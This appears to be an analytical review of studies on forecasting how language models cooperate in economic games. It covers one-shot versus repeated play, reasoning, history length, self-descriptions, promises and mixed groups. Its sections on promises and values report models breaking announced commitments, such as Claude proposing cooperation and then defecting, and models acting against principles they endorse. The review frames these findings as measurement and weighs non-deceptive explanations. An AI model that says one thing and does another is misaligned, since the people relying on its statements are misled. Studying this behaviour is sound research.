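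Suppose that the partner cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. A player that always cooperates earns 10 points on average. One that always defects earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. There are four later rounds on average, so its average total is 7. A player that cares only about its own points should therefore defect if the game has one round and cooperate with this partner if it repeats. Cooperation remains the better choice whenever the chance of another round is above one half.

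Tewolde and colleagues told six model configurations to maximise their own points. Five of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, defected almost every time in the one-shot games. Repeating the games raised average earnings from 7 per cent to 59 per cent of the way between the earnings from universal defection and those from universal cooperation. An evaluator relying on the one-shot scores would have expected almost no cooperation from these models in any game.

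The one-shot scores did not identify the best performers either. While the other models mostly defected in the one-shot games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of them and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. In repeated play, it had the lowest average earnings of the six models, though earnings are not the same as cooperation.

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether one-shot rankings carry over to repeated play. It compares three successive versions of seven open-weight models: a base version trained to predict text, a version further trained on example answers, and a final version optimised by its developers for human preferences or other rewards. Each version made one-shot choices and also played 200 rounds with copies of itself. The table shows the final version's cooperation rate minus that of the version trained on examples,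 in percentage points.

| Game | One-shot difference | Difference in repeated play | Models in which the difference moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 | 5 of 7 |
| Common-pool resource | +3.5 | −7.1 | 5 of 7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with donations | −1.7 | −4.2 | 4 of 7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 | 7 of 7 |
| Joint project with a threshold | +1.9 | +1.6 | 3 of 7 |
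| Trust game | −3.9 | +0.2 | 2 of 7 |

In four of the six games, the version that cooperated more on average in one-shot choices cooperated less in repeated play. Most of these reversals are uncertain because the seven models varied a lot. The exception is the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one player gives up some of their payoff, and extra volunteers add no benefit. In this game, the difference in cooperation between the versions fell from one-shot to repeated play in all seven models, and the 95 per cent interval for the average fall is about 5 to 15 percentage points. The intervals for the other five games include zero.

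Because of this reversal, a developer that checked only one-shot choices could conclude that the last stage of training had made its model slightly more willing to volunteer, then find copies of the model volunteering less over 200 rounds.

### What happens in the last round

Knowing which round is last tempts players to defect. Affonso measured how often models cooperated in each round of ten-round games. The table shows the percentages for six of the larger models playing against scripted partners, averaged over several cooperation games.

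| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 71 | 56 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 69 | 59 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 67 | 61 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 66 | 47 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 67 | 54 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 45 | 30 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at similar rates in the first round but were near opposite extremes in the last. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to the studies Affonso cites. Even the first nine rounds did not always predict the last. The two Claude Sonnet models both cooperated 100 per cent of the time in round one and were within about two percentage points of each other in round nine, but in the last round Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often as Sonnet 4.6.

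Most of Claude Opus 4.6's decline in cooperation came in round two, not from a sudden selfish turn at the end, and the scripted partners probably explain much of it. At least three of the thirteen partners in the prisoner's dilemma open by defecting, and another chooses at random. If the other nine open by cooperating, a model that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner would cooperate in 73 per cent of second rounds. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71 per cent across all the games. It cooperated 93 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a partner defected.

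These reaction rates add information that the opening choice lacks. Suppose two copies of a model start by cooperating and then follow the rates of Opus 4.6. A copy cooperates in the second round with a probability of 93 per cent. In each later round, if its partner cooperates with probability *x*, its own probability of cooperating in the next round is

0.928*x* + 0.045 × (1 − *x*)

Repeating this step brings cooperation down to about 59 per cent by round ten, because occasional lapses lead to retaliation. This is only an illustration, since Affonso did not run Opus 4.6 against itself and its reactions may change during a game. But it shows that cooperation can fall sharply after a perfect first round, even among players that nearly always return it.

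Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, while Gemini 3 Pro builds a reputation and then exploits it. He also acknowledges that the Claude models may just not apply backward induction to these games. Both explanations lead to the same forecast of how the Claude models will play a ten-round game, but a prompt that pointed out the advantage of defecting in the last round might change their play only if the second explanation is right.

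Some last-round defection may be habit. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more, even in the last round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but still defected in 32 per cent of last rounds. Three of the ten models in this comparison defected in the last round without any incentive.

The effect of announcing the last round also depends on the game. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu and colleagues gave models identical records of past play and told them either that this was the last round or that there was a 99 per cent chance of another. The second prompt also asked them to maximise long-run points. Averaged over the three training stages, restraint in the common-pool game was 44 per cent with the first prompt and 59 per cent with the second, while contributions in the public goods game were about 73 per cent with both.

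Even a model that knows the game is ending may play the last round differently from a one-shot game, because it has seen the earlier rounds. In the last round of a public goods game, showing models the record of past play lowered average contributions by 16 percentage points in the versions trained on example answers and by 12 points in the final versions, though the effect varied widely between models. A purely selfish player would have no reason to consult the record, since keeping the points earns more in the last round whatever happened before. An evaluator who uses a one-shot test to forecast last-round behaviour should therefore include some past rounds in the prompt.

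### Reasoning in one-shot games and in groups

If reasoning changes one-shot and group cooperation in the same way, an evaluator can use a one-shot test to check how turning reasoning on affects group play. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning in one-shot games, with 100 trials of each. In their public goods game, each of four players gives all or none of its points, and the players then split double the total equally.

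| Model | Average dictator gift (%) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | Cooperation in the public goods game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100 | 99 |
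| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32 | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning model in each pair gave and cooperated less, though the difference was small for Claude except in the dictator game. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to reason through fifteen steps before choosing, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop.

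Dictator game gifts can be a misleading guide to cooperation. DeepSeek V3 gave away almost half, like GPT-4o, but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Across the eight rows, the rank correlation with public goods cooperation is 0.60 for dictator gifts and 0.88 for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma was a good guide here, unlike in Bin Tareaf's experiment, but it and the public goods game both had a single round and similar all-or-nothing choices.

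Li and Shirado then had groups of four copies of GPT-4o or four copies of o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game. The one-shot results predicted play in these groups well. The GPT-4o groups cooperated at a very high rate throughout, and the o1 groups cooperated about 20 per cent of the time, the same as in the one-shot test. After ten rounds, average earnings were 3,932 points in the GPT-4o groups and 740 in the o1 groups.

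This is one of the clearest successes for a one-shot forecast, but the design made the forecast easier. The prompt described future interactions as uncertain and did not reveal that the game would repeat, so each decision stayed close to a one-shot choice. The study also compared only two models, so ranking them correctly is weak evidence for the method in general.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* reports a game in which seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, and then decided how much to give to their group's pool. The four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, gave an average of between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens, and their contributions tended to rise. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave an average of 5.4 and eventually gave nothing.

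Other reasoning models behaved differently. OpenAI's o3-mini gave steady amounts near 10 tokens at its low and medium reasoning settings, while o1-preview swung between high and low contributions. Average contributions were almost identical, at 9.2 tokens for o1-preview and 9.3 for o3-mini on its low setting. But o1-preview gave 15 or more tokens 44 per cent of the time and 5 or fewer 51 per cent of the time, while o3-mini on its low setting never gave 15 or more. These two patterns would have very different effects in a threshold game. More reasoning also did not steadily reduce giving. The average for o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at its low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the high setting, like o1-preview, had only one run.

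DeepSeek V3 contributed 14.3 tokens on average in this experiment and never gave 5 or fewer, although it cooperated in only 23 per cent of Li and Shirado's one-shot public goods games. The option to reward and punish may explain some of the difference, since DeepSeek V3 chose the group with sanctions 98 per cent of the time. The prompts and the range of possible contributions also differed. An evaluator who relied on the one-shot result would have rejected a model that contributed dependably in the longer game.

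The effect of reasoning can change direction between experiments. DeepSeek R1 cooperated less than DeepSeek V3 in all three of Li and Shirado's games, but slightly more in Affonso's repeated cooperation games (37 per cent compared with 31). Reasoning made almost no difference to the average cooperation of two other models in the same experiment.

Tewolde and colleagues disagree with the two 2025 papers about what separates cooperative models from selfish ones. In their one-shot games, the newer models defected whether or not they reasoned first. They speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models. They also told the models to maximise points, which probably matters too. This instruction could explain why GPT-4o cooperated far less in their games than in Li and Shirado's, although asking it to reason step by step may also have contributed.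 For recent models, knowing whether a model has a reasoning mode is therefore a poor substitute for testing the exact configuration.

### How much of the past the model can see

A one-shot test has no history, but an agent in a long game may read a record of dozens of rounds before each choice. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the length of this record from 0 to 80 rounds. They had copies of seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and told the models in the prompt that another round was very likely.

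With no visible history, many models' cooperation was close to zero in the public goods and trust games. Showing two past rounds raised it sharply for most models. With longer histories, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95 per cent or more in the other 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92 per cent with two visible rounds to 21 per cent with 80. In the public goods game, Llama 4 Scout's fell from 83 to 46 per cent. A test without history would thus have underestimated how much many of these models cooperate when they see a few past rounds, and a test showing only a few rounds would have overestimated how much many of them cooperate when they see a long history.

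A likely explanation is that old defections stay in the prompt. Suppose one player defects by chance and its partner retaliates. With a two-round history, both moves disappear after two more rounds of cooperation, but with an 80-round history they remain for most of a long game, and each new retaliation adds another defection. The researchers tested this by replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the history mattered more than its length.

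Reasoning seems to strengthen the effect, as the decline was often smaller when the models chose without writing out their reasoning first. The researchers also trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation then rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation, so the model may also have learned simply to cooperate.

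Long records also make cooperation rates less predictable from run to run. Repeated runs usually gave similar rates with two visible rounds but could diverge widely with 80, because one early defection might or might not set off a chain of retaliation. Each setting had only three runs, too few to measure this spread well.

Tewolde and colleagues compared records of two, three and four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and found that repeated play changed little with the amount of visible history. Despite the apparent contradiction, this finding and the results of *The Memory Curse* can both be correct, because most of the damage in that paper appeared with longer records.

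In *COOPSHIFT*, the trained versions of the models reacted more strongly to a long history than the base versions did. Extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered average cooperation by 1 percentage point in the base versions, 8 points in the versions trained on example answers and 11 points in the final versions. Cooperation fell in all seven models at both later stages, but rose in five of the seven base versions. Most of the added sensitivity was already present after training on example answers, so the later optimisation for preferences or rewards cannot explain all of it.

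A short trial of the group game may not detect this problem. In the first three rounds, a model that can see forty past rounds receives the same history as one that can see two, because at most two rounds have been played. The forty-round record is not full until round 41. An evaluator can avoid waiting that long by giving the model a prepared record of the length it will see in deployment, with a few defections included, and checking whether the model returns to cooperation.

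## Forecasting behaviour from what models say they value or will do

Asking a model about itself takes even less effort than having it play a game. A model might describe itself as generous, say that it values fairness, work out which of two strategies earns more, or promise its partners that it will contribute. These statements differ in how directly they bear on play. A self-description is about behaviour in general, while a promise is about a specific action at a specific time. An answer about payoffs does not describe the model's behaviour, so it predicts play only if the model acts on it.

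### Self-descriptions

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared self-ratings with choices in 24 models. Each model rated itself from 1 to 7 on 15 statements about altruism, and Andric converted the average to a percentage. Each model also faced 17 choices between a selfish option and one that helped someone else, such as keeping $10 or splitting it with a stranger. On average, the models rated themselves 77.5 per cent altruistic and picked the helpful option 65.6 per cent of the time.

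Andric calls this gap overconfidence, but the two percentages measure different things. An average rating of 5.65 out of 7 converts to 77.5 per cent, but it is not a prediction that the model will help in 77.5 per cent of cases. If helping had required a larger sacrifice, the rate of helping would probably have been lower, while the self-ratings would have stayed the same. A better test is whether models with higher self-ratings also helped more often, because it does not depend on the two scales matching. The table shows some of the models that Andric singles out, including several extreme cases.

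| Model | Self-rating (%) | Helpful choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92 | 73 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 89 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 89 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81 | 85 |
| Mistral Nemo | 79 | 48 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 62 |

Across all 24 models, self-ratings and choices correlated at 0.36, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.04 to 0.66. The estimate is close to the typical correlation between SVO and cooperation in people, but the sample is too small to distinguish it from zero, so it remains unclear whether self-ratings can rank models by their choices.

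The self-ratings poorly predicted the level of each model's behaviour. Subtracting the average gap of 11.9 points from every self-rating still leaves a typical error of about 11 points, while predicting 65.6 per cent for every model gives a typical error of 8.8 points.

Andric also had the models sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest. All the models strongly linked the positive words with helping others, but their scores on this task correlated with their choices at only 0.22. Many models scored close to the maximum, which limited how strong the correlation could be.

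None of this involved group play. The prompts asked models to advise a friend, and advice can differ sharply from a model's own choices, as it did for Llama 4 Scout in the dictator game.

### Declared values

Asking about specific values gives more detail but may not distinguish the models any better. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire that scores ten values, including benevolence, security and power. They then gave the models four-option questions built from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, each option reflecting a different value. Forty-seven people completed the questionnaire and a sample of the Reddit-based questions.

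The models' value profiles in the scenarios were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. On the questionnaire, most pairs correlated above 0.85, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the exception. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. A test that gives every model nearly the same profile is of little use for predicting which model will cooperate more.

This agreement does not show that the preferences are equally strong, because a correlation compares only the shape of two profiles. Suppose one model picks benevolent options 15 per cent of the time and power-seeking ones 5 per cent, another picks them 20 and 0 per cent, and both pick each of the other eight values 10 per cent of the time. Their profiles correlate perfectly, although the second model has stronger preferences. Differences in strength might help to forecast play, but Huang and colleagues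 did not test this.

The models' declared values also correlated only weakly with the values in their own choices, at 0.32, compared with 0.41 in people. These correlations compare priorities across the ten values, so they do not show whether models that declare more benevolence than others also act more benevolently. The questionnaire was also more sensitive to wording than the scenarios were, as rewriting the prompt changed its scores by about 9 per cent on average, compared with 2.5 per cent for the scenarios.

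Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles and then presented specific cases. They estimated how often a model endorsed a principle across ten paraphrases and how often it followed that principle in the cases. For GPT-4.1, the two rates differed by an average of 20 percentage points on five fairness topics and 62 points on four reciprocity topics. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the differences were 25 and 29 points. The reciprocity result is discouraging for forecasts of repeated games, where returning cooperation is important. However, some of the difference may be reasonable, because the cases varied the stakes and the model's role, and a sensible principle can have exceptions.

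### Correct answers about payoffs

Huynh and colleagues tested whether a model that knows which action earns more will take it. In their collective-risk game, six copies of a model try to fill a shared pool. In rounds one, five and ten, they asked the first player which of two plans earns more money on average. In the first plan, the player pays 2 units every round, the group reaches the target, and the player keeps 20 units. In the second, the player pays nothing, the group misses the target, and the player keeps all 40 units unless the loss occurs.

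The games had risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The two plans earn the same at 0.5, so the second plan is the correct answer at 0.1 and the first is correct at 0.9. The table compares the players' answers with what they contributed over the whole game.

| Model | Correct answers, all risks (%) | Answered that paying nothing earns more, risk 0.1 (%) | Same answer, risk 0.9 (%) | Units paid, risk 0.1 | Units paid, risk 0.9 |
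|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20.2 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 99 | 100 | 3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84 | 93 | 7 | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33 | 100 | 100 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 77 | 67 | 32.8 | 34.4 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost completely reversed their answers, but their average payment rose only from 20.1 to 20.3 units. An evaluator forecasting from these answers would have expected them to pay nothing at low risk, and would have been wrong by half of each player's money. Qwen always answered that paying nothing earns more, yet it paid 18 units.

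The models had not misread the rules, since they answered all 3,600 questions about them correctly. Gemini was also right every time when it calculated the average cash from paying nothing, but it still paid 20 units.

These answers don't necessarily contradict the models' play. The original prompt never told the models to maximise their money, and a player may prefer a safe plan to one that earns more on average. Huynh and colleagues calculated how much a player would have to dislike risk to pay at a risk of 0.1. They used a standard formula in which ending with *w* units has a value of

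*w*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

A higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk. For γ below 1, a player prefers a certain 20 units to a gamble on 40 when

20^(1 − γ) ≥ (1 − *p*) × 40^(1 − γ)

where *p* is the risk of losing everything. At a risk of 0.1, γ must be at least 0.85. This is a very strong dislike of risk. A player with a γ of 0.85 would be willing to swap an even chance of winning 40 units for a certain 0.4 units. The groups of people in the original experiment did not behave this way, as none of them reached the target at a risk of 0.1 and half did at 0.9. But it remains a possible explanation for a model that pays the same amount at every positive risk.

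Removing the risk gives a clearer test, because neither dislike of risk nor concern for the group can then explain paying. The player chooses between a certain 20 units and a certain 40, there is no loss to prevent, and the pool pays nothing back. Four of the five models still paid about as much as they did at other risks, as the second column below shows. Huynh and colleagues then used more neutral wording and told the models that only their own final cash mattered. The other columns show what each model paid under that prompt.

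| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Cash goal, no risk | Cash goal, risk 0.1 | Cash goal, risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the original prompt, risk aversion could fully explain only GPT-5.6 Luna's play. When the prompt stated the cash goal, Claude and Gemini also played as strongly risk-averse players would, paying almost nothing when there was no risk and a fair share at a risk of 0.1. Neutral wording alone had left most of the zero-risk payments in place, so the change came mainly from stating the goal.

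The payoff questions did not cover the zero-risk game, so the best evidence against risk aversion compares the models' payments with the game's arithmetic rather than with their answers.

### Promises to other players

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, counted broken promises by nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. The prompt gave a model its own public announcement and those of the other players, then asked for its private choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases. The rate was 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B, 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and between 54 and 67 per cent for the other seven models.

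These rates are easy to misread because the researchers assigned the announcements and covered every possible combination. A model that ignored its announcements would contradict them half the time in the three games with two options and five times out of six in the three games with six options. If all six games count equally, it would break 66.7 per cent of its promises without any intention to deceive. GPT-5 Mini's rate was exactly 66.7 per cent in groups of three, four and five, and every other model except Qwen3-30B was within 13 percentage points of that. The assigned announcements probably had little influence on most of the models, which were prompted to maximise their payout.

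The models' written reasoning fits this interpretation. GPT-5.1 graded the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most models, the majority of it showed no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. However, a model may not write down everything that influences its choice.

Models broke their promises 72.9 per cent of the time on average when they could gain by doing so without hurting the others, and 38.4 per cent of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense. The second figure is more relevant to free-riding.

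A change of plan that looks harmless can lose everyone money if several players make it. In the study's volunteer's dilemma, volunteers earn nothing, and the other players earn $1 each if anyone volunteers. If nobody does, everyone loses $5. When three players have all promised to volunteer, one can back out and earn $1 at no cost to the others. Shi and colleagues count this as a gain without harm because they assume that the other two keep their promises. But if the three players are copies of one model and each independently backs out 73 per cent of the time, all three back out and lose $5 each in 39 per cent of games.

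Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. But a model might still keep promises it writes itself, because it can announce what it was already going to do. *When Agents Lie* (2026) extends the question to repeated games and mixed groups, and reports separate deception rates for the majority and minority models.

Some evidence suggests that models play more consistently when they write messages before choosing. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had copies of four small models play repeated two-player games, with or without a one-sentence message before each choice. Players changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them, and they cooperated more often with messages. The effect was large for Qwen 2.5 7B and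 Granite 3.3 8B, which switched in more than 90 per cent of rounds without messages, and much smaller for Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B. The experiment did not measure how often players kept their promises, but it suggests that a test without messages may poorly predict how models play in a group whose members can talk.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) measured what models do after writing a conciliatory message. They told two copies of a model how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each send an apology, and then asked both for their next move. The table shows how often a model cooperated after apologising.

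| Model | After defecting against a cooperator (%) | After both had defected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 99 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 49 |

After defecting, Claude was more likely to cooperate on its next move if it apologised, whereas Mistral was less likely to. Without an apology, Claude cooperated only 41 per cent of the time after defecting alone and 51 per cent after both players had defected. Mistral cooperated 94 per cent of the time after mutual defection if it did not apologise, nearly twice its rate after an apology. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, which leaves too few cases without an apology for a useful comparison. Because the models chose when to apologise, these differences do not show that apologising changed their next move.

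Many apologies included an explicit commitment, but Ufeoshi and colleagues give only selected examples, which don't show how often the models kept their commitments. In one, Gemini said it would cooperate and did. In another, Claude proposed that both players cooperate, but then defected.

A model that takes on a penalty as part of its apology may still not cooperate afterwards. In a second experiment, apologising models could take on some of the other player's penalty. After defecting while the other player cooperated, Claude did this in 14 of 30 cases but then cooperated in only 5 of those 14. Mistral did it in all 30 cases and cooperated in 18. Gemini apologised without taking on any of the penalty in 22 cases and cooperated in all of them, but its partner defected in 18, so an evaluator who expected mutual cooperation after Gemini's apologies would usually have been wrong.

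### Why words and actions differ

One possible explanation is that models tend to agree with statements about themselves. Andric's scale guards only weakly against this, because agreement indicates selfishness on just three of its 15 statements. A model that answered 6 to every statement would score 70 per cent, and one that always answered 7 would score 80 per cent. The average was 77.5 per cent, so blanket agreement could produce a typical score, but not the scores above 80 per cent, such as Mistral Large's 92. Reporting the three reversed statements separately would show how much of the average comes from agreement.

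Agreeableness cannot easily explain the models' answers about payoffs in the collective-risk game. They gave the unflattering answer that keeping their money earned more when the risk was low, and then contributed anyway.

Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may calculate when asked a question but follow a familiar habit, such as paying an equal share, when asked to act. The payments at zero risk fit this idea, as does the sharp fall in Claude's and Gemini's payments once the prompt stated a goal. However, that goal was selfish, so its content may have mattered more than the reminder that there was a goal. Telling models to maximise the group's total payoff would help separate these effects, because a model pursuing that goal should also pay nothing at zero risk.

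Confusion about action names better explains some of the broken commitments. In Ufeoshi and colleagues' game, Option A means defection and the numbers are penalties, so lower is better. In the compensation experiment, Mistral apologised in all 30 cases where its partner had exploited it, and wrote of rebuilding trust and cooperation. It also urged both players to choose Option A next, and then chose Option A itself every time. The option it named therefore predicted its move perfectly, even though its talk of cooperation would have led a reader to expect the other move.

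This looks more like confusion than an attempt to deceive. A player who secretly planned to defect would want its partner to choose Option B, because defecting against a cooperator brings no penalty, while mutual defection brings a penalty of at least 6 points. Experimenters could test this by swapping the labels and by expressing the payoffs as gains. If the mismatch disappears, confusion is the likely cause. Label confusion cannot explain the results of the collective-risk game, because the actions in that game are amounts of money.

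An experimenter could test the habit explanation by asking the payoff question immediately before the move and leaving the answer in the prompt. If contributions then followed the answers, the models had probably not been using the calculation when they chose. If contributions stayed the same, risk aversion or some other preference would be a more likely explanation. But answering the question may change how a model plays, so the result would forecast a deployed agent's behaviour only if that agent were also asked the question before acting.

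## Forecasting mixed groups from how each model plays with its own copies

A self-play run shows what a model does over many rounds, so an evaluator who has one need not rely on questionnaires or the model's description of itself. In deployment, however, the model may share a group with other models. Five models can fill six seats in 210 ways, only five of which are self-play. An evaluator would save a lot of work if those five results predicted the other 205.

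Huynh and colleagues provide unusually complete data for testing such forecasts. They ran 3,950 collective-risk games in which Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played with their own copies, with scripted partners and in mixed groups of two models. For each split of the six seats between two models, they ran 30 games, ten at each of three risks (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9).

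### How much room for error a group has

At these three risks, groups of six Claude, Gemini or Grok copies reached the 120-unit target in all 60 of their games. Six copies of Luna reached it in 47 games, and six copies of Qwen in none. Across all risk levels, Qwen's copies contributed 2 units in 99 per cent of their decisions during the first nine rounds, which typically brought the pool to 108. Another 2 units from each copy would have met the target, but 95 per cent of the copies contributed nothing in round ten.

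The three models with perfect records had very different margins. Gemini's copies almost always contributed exactly 20 units each, just enough to reach the target. Claude's copies averaged 20.9 units each, which put the pool about 5 units above the target. Grok's averaged 35.1, which put it about 90 units above.

These margins matter when even one partner contributes less. Five copies of Gemini with one of Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while five copies of Claude with one of Qwen reached it in all 30. In self-play, Gemini and Claude differ by less than one unit per copy and both always reach the target, so their success rates alone would not have predicted which could make up for a partner's lower contribution.

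### Adding up the self-play averages

A simple forecast for a mixed group adds up what its members pay in self-play. If a group has *k* copies of model A, which average *a* units each, and the rest are copies of model B, which average *b*, the forecast is

*k* × *a* + (6 − *k*) × *b*

The forecast is success if this sum is at least 120. Huynh and colleagues do not make this forecast, but their tables have enough data to test it. The self-play averages at risks of 0.1 and 0.9 are 20.9 for Claude, 20.0 for Gemini, 19.9 for Luna, 18.4 for Qwen and 35.1 for Grok.

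| Group | Forecast total | Games that reached the target, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Gemini, 1 Qwen | 118.4 | 11 |
| 5 Luna, 1 Qwen | 117.9 | 9 |
| 5 Claude, 1 Qwen | 122.9 | 30 |
| 5 Qwen, 1 Gemini | 112.0 | 0 |
| 5 Qwen, 1 Claude | 112.9 | 7 |
| 5 Qwen, 1 Grok | 127.1 | 25 |
| 5 Luna, 1 Grok | 134.6 | 23 |
| 3 Claude, 3 Qwen | 117.9 | 23 |
| 3 Gemini, 3 Luna | 119.7 | 28 |

If success means reaching the target in more than half of the games, the forecast is right in the first seven rows and wrong in the last two. Over all 50 mixed groups, it is right for 43, only slightly better than predicting success for every group, which would be right for 39. The forecast identifies all 11 groups that usually failed, but it also predicts failure for seven that usually succeeded.

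Five of these seven errors are in the mixtures of Gemini and Luna. Their forecasts lie between 119.5 and 119.9, just below the target of 120, yet these groups succeeded in 87 to 100 per cent of games. The averages are misleading because most copies of Luna pay exactly 20 and a few pay less. A group that collects 120 units in four games out of five and 118 in the fifth averages 119.6 but succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Rounding Luna's average up from 19.9 to 20 would correct all five errors, but an evaluator who saw only the averages would have had no reason to round, and a forecast that depends on a tenth of a unit per copy is fragile. Drawing each player's total at random from the self-play records, instead of adding averages, would probably work better.

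The other two errors have a different cause. Groups with two copies of Claude and four of Qwen succeeded in 21 of 30 games, and groups with three of each succeeded in 23, although their forecasts of 115.4 and 117.9 were too low for success. Both models contribute more when grouped with each other than with their own copies. A single Qwen beside five copies of Claude averaged 20.5 units, about 2 more than in self-play, and a single Claude beside five copies of Qwen averaged 21.4. Better self-play measurements would not fix these errors, because the models contribute different amounts in mixed groups.

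The averages also depend on the prompt. When Huynh and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing the rules, Grok's self-play average fell to 20.6 in one version and Qwen's to 18.0. With those averages, the forecast for five copies of Qwen and one of Grok would be 110.6 instead of 127.1, which changes the prediction from success to failure. When they removed two phrases hinting at an equal split, Qwen's average rose to 34.7. They ran the mixed groups only with the original prompt, so we don't know whether play in those groups would change as the forecast does.

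### Beside generous partners

Adding averages assumes that a model pays the same amount whoever its partners are. This can be far from true in groups containing Grok. The table gives the average payment per copy for each of the other models.

| Model | Self-play | With 1 Grok | With 2 | With 3 | With 4 | With 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.9 | 20.9 | 19.5 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| Gemini | 20.0 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 16.3 | 14.6 |
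| Luna | 19.9 | 18.7 | 18.0 | 14.3 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen | 18.4 | 19.1 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 23.4 | 20.8 |

Luna paid about half its usual amount in groups with five copies of Grok. These groups still reached the target in 29 of 30 games because Grok paid far more than its share. The forecast of success was therefore right, although the forecast of Luna's payment was badly wrong. The error matters more for earnings, because at a risk of 0.9 Luna could expect to keep 30.6 units in these groups and each copy of Grok only 5.8. A company that had deployed Grok would have paid for most of Luna's protection against that risk, which neither model's self-play results would have suggested.

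Claude and Gemini pay less than 2 units per round for a different reason than Luna does. About nine tenths of their shortfall came after the pool had reached the target of 120, when further payments were pointless. Only about a third of Luna's did, because Luna starts saving while the group still needs money. This can make the group miss its target if Luna's copies have only one generous partner. Five copies of Luna with one of Grok failed in 7 of 30 games, although their forecast total is almost 15 units above the target.

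Grok's average also describes individual games poorly. With scripted partners, it opened with 4 units in 103 of 200 games and with 2 in the other 97, then mostly repeated that amount. It contributed 38.0 units on average after opening with 4, and 23.3 after opening with 2. Some groups therefore get a partner that contributes far more than a fair share, while others get one that contributes only a little more.

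### Scripted partners separate habit from response

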